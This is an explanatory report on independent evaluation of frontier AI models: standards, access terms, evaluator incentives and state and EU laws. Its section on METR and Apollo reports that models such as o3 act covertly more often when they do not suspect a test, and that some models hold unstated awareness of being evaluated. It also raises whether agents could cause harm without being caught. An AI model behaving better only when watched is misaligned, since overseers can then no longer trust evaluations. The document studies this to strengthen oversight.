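Evaluators have no right to enter an AI company, and they have mostly negotiated individually with developers that could choose another evaluator. Since 2025 they have tried to agree on common terms to ask for, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require some outside assessment.

### The AEF-1 standard

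The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, published its AEF-1 standard in 2025 to set minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND. It also reports that the European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under EU law, has endorsed key provisions.

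As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 covers five conditions. The last column gives an example of each from recent practice.

| Condition | What an evaluator needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Open-ended queries to the model at the least, and ideally its internals | By January 2026 no outside evaluator was known to have worked with a closed model's internals |
| Computing power | Enough to explore and to repeat tests with changes | OpenAI supplied the computing credits for METR's Hugging Face inquiry |
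| Time | Enough for a thorough assessment | SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, one fewer than agreed |
| Autonomy | Control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results | Anthropic must approve reports by evaluators in its lowest tier |
| Transparency | Openness about methods | METR explained how it had used AI agents to analyse OpenAI's transcripts |

The minimum for access is easy to meet, because any paying customer can already send a model open-ended queries. Autonomy is much harder to meet, because a developer that can edit or block a report controls how the results appear. The conditions on time and computing power leave the two sides to argue over how much is enough. The 20 business days that researchers proposed in January 2026 would be easier to enforce.

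Two founding members have since accepted terms that seem to conflict with the condition on autonomy. In October 2026 SecureBio was reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's risk report under the approval rule in the table, and METR published a review that Anthropic could have vetoed. AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so members can presumably do such work if they don't claim it meets the standard. Readers can use AEF-1 to judge a finished evaluation, but it does not commit anyone to refusing bad terms.

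Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access for others to assess its work. A developer could also meet every condition once and never invite the evaluator back.

### The researchers' letter

While AEF-1 concerns the conditions of a test, a public letter of 18 September 2026 was largely about who should carry it out. More than 100 AI researchers signed it that day, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. By mid-October more than 200 had signed, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The signatories wanted evaluators inside AI companies to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

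The Straits Times quotes their minimum conditions for independence. Evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies" or have other significant business with them, and should not accept any reward that depends on what they find. Accenture would not meet these conditions because of its joint business with Anthropic.

But the condition on payment allows a developer to pay a flat fee, which METR's own rule forbids. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that the signatories were too lenient, since plants there could get favourable reports without making the fee depend on them.

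Protection from retaliation is the hardest demand to put into a contract. A developer that dislikes a report can let the agreement expire and blame its schedule or budget, and outsiders could not easily prove otherwise. It would help to have a fixed term that continues past the first critical report and a duty to give reasons for any refusal.

### METR's questions and Apollo's tools

In October METR published a proposal for how developers could work with it to inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI. It covers three subjects:

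- **Alignment.** What a developer's internal incidents reveal, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment.
- **Control.** Whether the developer's own agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **Acceleration.** How much AI is speeding up the developer's progress.

Tests of a finished model cannot settle any of these. METR would need incident records, monitoring systems and people willing to talk, which is why it also asked for private interviews with staff. By the end of November it had published an assessment of acceleration at Anthropic and agreed to study a single training run at OpenAI. METR's proposal is therefore more a list of what the public still does not know than of terms METR could insist on.

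Apollo Research wants better tools for testing the model itself. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which it wrote with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), another founding member of the Forum, argues for deeper white-box access, meaning access to a model's internal workings. Apollo is concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave better during it.

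Part of the evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the reasoning of its o3 model. An outsider who can only send queries could not have run this experiment. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, the rate at which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

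Reading the chain of thought is not enough either. When Anthropic examined activity inside Mythos Preview, it found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model had expressed.

Apollo Research therefore asks for a higher minimum than AEF-1 sets. It says evaluators should get the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with weaker safeguards, all relevant tools, and the model's activations. If a developer suppresses evaluation awareness during its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. It also says they should get whatever access the developer's own evaluators had, unless the company can show that outside evaluators do not need it.

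These results are good evidence that awareness affects tests for deception, but weaker support for applying the same minimum to every evaluation. A team checking whether customers can bypass a filter may not need activations. Apollo specialises in detecting deception, so it is asking for the tools that work requires.

Groups also differ on what equal treatment with the developer's staff means. Under Apollo's rule, a company that never looked inside its model would not have to let outsiders do so either, which may be why Apollo also asks for a fixed minimum. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The developer would have to explain any refusal, and evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly.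 This access standard protects evaluators better against a developer that does little testing of its own, but it requires the developer to trust them with far more.

### How a common minimum could change the bargain

Evaluators would have more influence if they all refused terms below some minimum. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a full assessment is worth 5 to a developer in public trust, less 2 for staff time and exposure, for a net gain of 3. A narrower assessment by a less demanding evaluator is worth 4, less 0.5, for a net gain of 3.5, so the developer will choose the narrower one. If no credible evaluator offers it, the developer's only alternative to the full assessment is no assessment, and it should accept the full one.

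The minimum cannot be too high, though. If evaluators demanded so much that a full assessment cost the developer 5.5, the developer would do better with no assessment. METR or Apollo would then have no view of the company instead of a limited one.

Evaluators also have a reason to undercut one another. Suppose two groups are competing for one place inside a company. A full assessment is worth 4 to the group that does it, and a narrow one is worth 3. If both hold out for a full assessment, each has a half chance of getting it, which is worth 2 on average. If one quietly agrees to a narrow assessment instead, it gets 3. *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* warned of such "races to the bottom" and proposed an international body to prevent them.

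If the group lost 1.5 in reputation or funding by undercutting, it would gain only 1.5 and would do better to hold out, provided the other group did too. Someone has to impose that loss. Donors could require the evaluators they fund to meet AEF-1, or to explain publicly why an evaluation did not. Readers could discount reports that fall short, but only if contracts let evaluators describe their terms, as OpenAI's contracts with its assessors now do.

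Regulators could do more by accepting only evaluations that meet the standard as proof that a developer has met its legal duties. In the example, a narrow assessment that no regulator accepts might be worth 2 to the developer instead of 4. After costs, the developer would gain 1.5 from the narrow assessment and 3 from the full one, so it would have no reason to look for a less demanding evaluator. The European AI Office's endorsement of parts of AEF-1 is a step toward this.

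A common minimum could also shut out newcomers. The Straits Times reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight. That caution applies to evaluators as well as developers. A university group that can test a model only through ordinary queries may still find something important, but its work might not count under Apollo's minimum. AEF-1 requires less access, which leaves room for such groups.

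### The developers' case

Developers present outside assessment as an addition to their own work. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body formed by leading developers, describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and outsiders can support both stages "where appropriate". Charnock and colleagues found similar wording in the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use outside evaluators "as appropriate", and OpenAI does so "when available and feasible", with each company deciding what is appropriate or feasible.

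This caution comes partly from the fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Evaluators working on site are likely to come across more sensitive material, sometimes by accident, than those who test a model remotely. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a company can protect its systems better when outsiders use them on its premises. It can supervise the evaluators, limit what they take out of the building, and require a waiting period before they work for a competitor.

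Developers may also worry that evaluators will uncover misconduct that damages the company's reputation or leads to lawsuits. The public has little reason to sympathise, but while access is voluntary, a company that expects trouble can keep evaluators out. Clear rules on what evaluators must do when a court demands their records would reduce the risk.

A stronger argument is that the science is immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much about how a model behaves outside the settings in which researchers tested it. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results vary more as testers move from single models to groups of agents. "It's a mess," she said. OpenAI says many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, whereas today's models use tools and keep track of long tasks.

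These are good reasons for lawmakers not to write particular tests or pass marks into law, because the tests may soon be out of date. They do not justify short deadlines or control over what evaluators publish. Evaluators with uncertain methods need more time to check their results and more freedom to explain the weaknesses. They can also avoid commercial ties with the company they are examining, even while the science is immature.

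### What governments have required so far

The table compares the main instruments. SB 813 and AB 1405 are California laws, and SB 315 is an Illinois law.

| Instrument | Whom it binds, and to what | Who enforces it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies that pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Signed 29 September 2026 |
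| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Companies that sign it, which must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models | The European Commission, under the AI Act | Enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| SB 813 | Organisations that want the state to recognise them as AI verifiers | California's Government Operations Agency | 2028 |
| AB 1405 | AI auditors, who must register | California | 2029 |
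| SB 315 | Large frontier developers, which must undergo a yearly independent audit | Illinois | 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Large frontier developers, which would undergo an assessment every six months | The Commerce Department would license the assessors | Not yet law |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the accord, according to NPR. Independent evaluation is one of four measures in the one-page document, but the signatories did not agree on how evaluators should work, Reuters reported. A company could therefore hire a business partner as its evaluator for a week and still plausibly claim to have complied. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which leaves enforcement to public opinion.

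The EU Code is the only instrument already in force that names independent outside evaluators and is backed by a regulator. It does not define "appropriate" access for these evaluators, but it is more specific about the company's own testers. Apollo Research notes that adequate access for the company's testers includes the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations and gradients. Apollo wants the European AI Office to narrow this gap by issuing guidelines on what outside evaluators need, which it could do without new legislation.

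California has set up a system for recognising verifiers but does not require anyone to use them. Kalkar and colleagues explain that an organisation can earn the designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. It would still need an invitation from a developer. The designation could help customers tell a serious evaluator from a lenient one, and future laws could refer to it. Connecticut is running a similar but smaller pilot in which the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems.

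Of the state laws that Kalkar and colleagues list as enacted, only Illinois's clearly requires developers to undergo audits. Companies must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the law, as Charnock and colleagues quote it. Among other things, the law requires them to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risk. An auditor could perhaps confirm that a company had done all this without judging whether its safeguards were good enough. The word "retain" also suggests that the company will choose its auditor, and probably pay it.

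The federal bill would go further, requiring assessments twice as often and allowing only licensed organisations to do them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that its main benefit would be a market for verification, which would draw in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. That market could ease the shortage of evaluators, though it might first attract firms that see routine approvals as easy business. The licences would come from the Commerce Department, which also houses the testing institute whose director left after four days in 2026, so they might not protect evaluators from political pressure.

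### Arguments over compulsion

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more documents would not be enough, because many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. Someone independent has to examine the private evidence, but a voluntary system lets the companies with the most to hide decline. Compulsory assessment would remove that option and reduce the competitive disadvantage of cooperating, because a developer that delays a release for an assessment loses less if its rivals have to do the same. American law already provides for on-site inspections in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

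The public seems to agree. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for developers even if AI advanced more slowly as a result. A Fathom survey, in which 67% had a positive impression of independent verification organisations, is weaker evidence because Fathom promotes such organisations. Neither poll asked people to choose between particular laws.

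Many scientists also want binding rules. In a separate letter in October, 400 scientists from 34 countries considered voluntary commitments insufficient and called for an international body to oversee how companies contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, replied that the AI Act was already enough to deal with rogue AI, according to The News International. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who did not sign, blames the recent incidents on engineering failures. That gives little reason to oppose inspections, which also find engineering failures.

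Kalkar and colleagues support independent verification but warn against legislating too early. They write that "momentum is outpacing design" and that mandates without sound institutions can let the industry capture its overseers. They think this has already begun, because developers increasingly set the terms for evaluators working in their offices. Charnock and colleagues, however, want developers to start hosting embedded evaluators voluntarily now and improve the arrangements as they learn. METR's progress at Anthropic supports this approach, since nobody could have written the October agreement without the earlier reviews. Kalkar and colleagues' warning applies better to the later risk that lawmakers will copy terms that suited the companies.

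Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that audits could become "a checkbox exercise". They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so no one could honestly comply with a law that required them today.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the model version and use that the evaluator examined. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois therefore suits matters that change slowly, such as who can stop a release and whether staff can report problems safely. Evaluators need continuing access to keep up with changes to the models themselves.

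Gujarat's audits were already mandatory and many still contained false readings, so requiring audits may not be enough to make them accurate. Illinois will make audits compulsory, but if developers choose their own auditors, as seems likely, it will keep the arrangement that the Gujarat researchers replaced.

Illinois could avoid the same outcome by having the state assign auditors, or by paying a second team to repeat some of the work. Brundage and colleagues propose adding an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.
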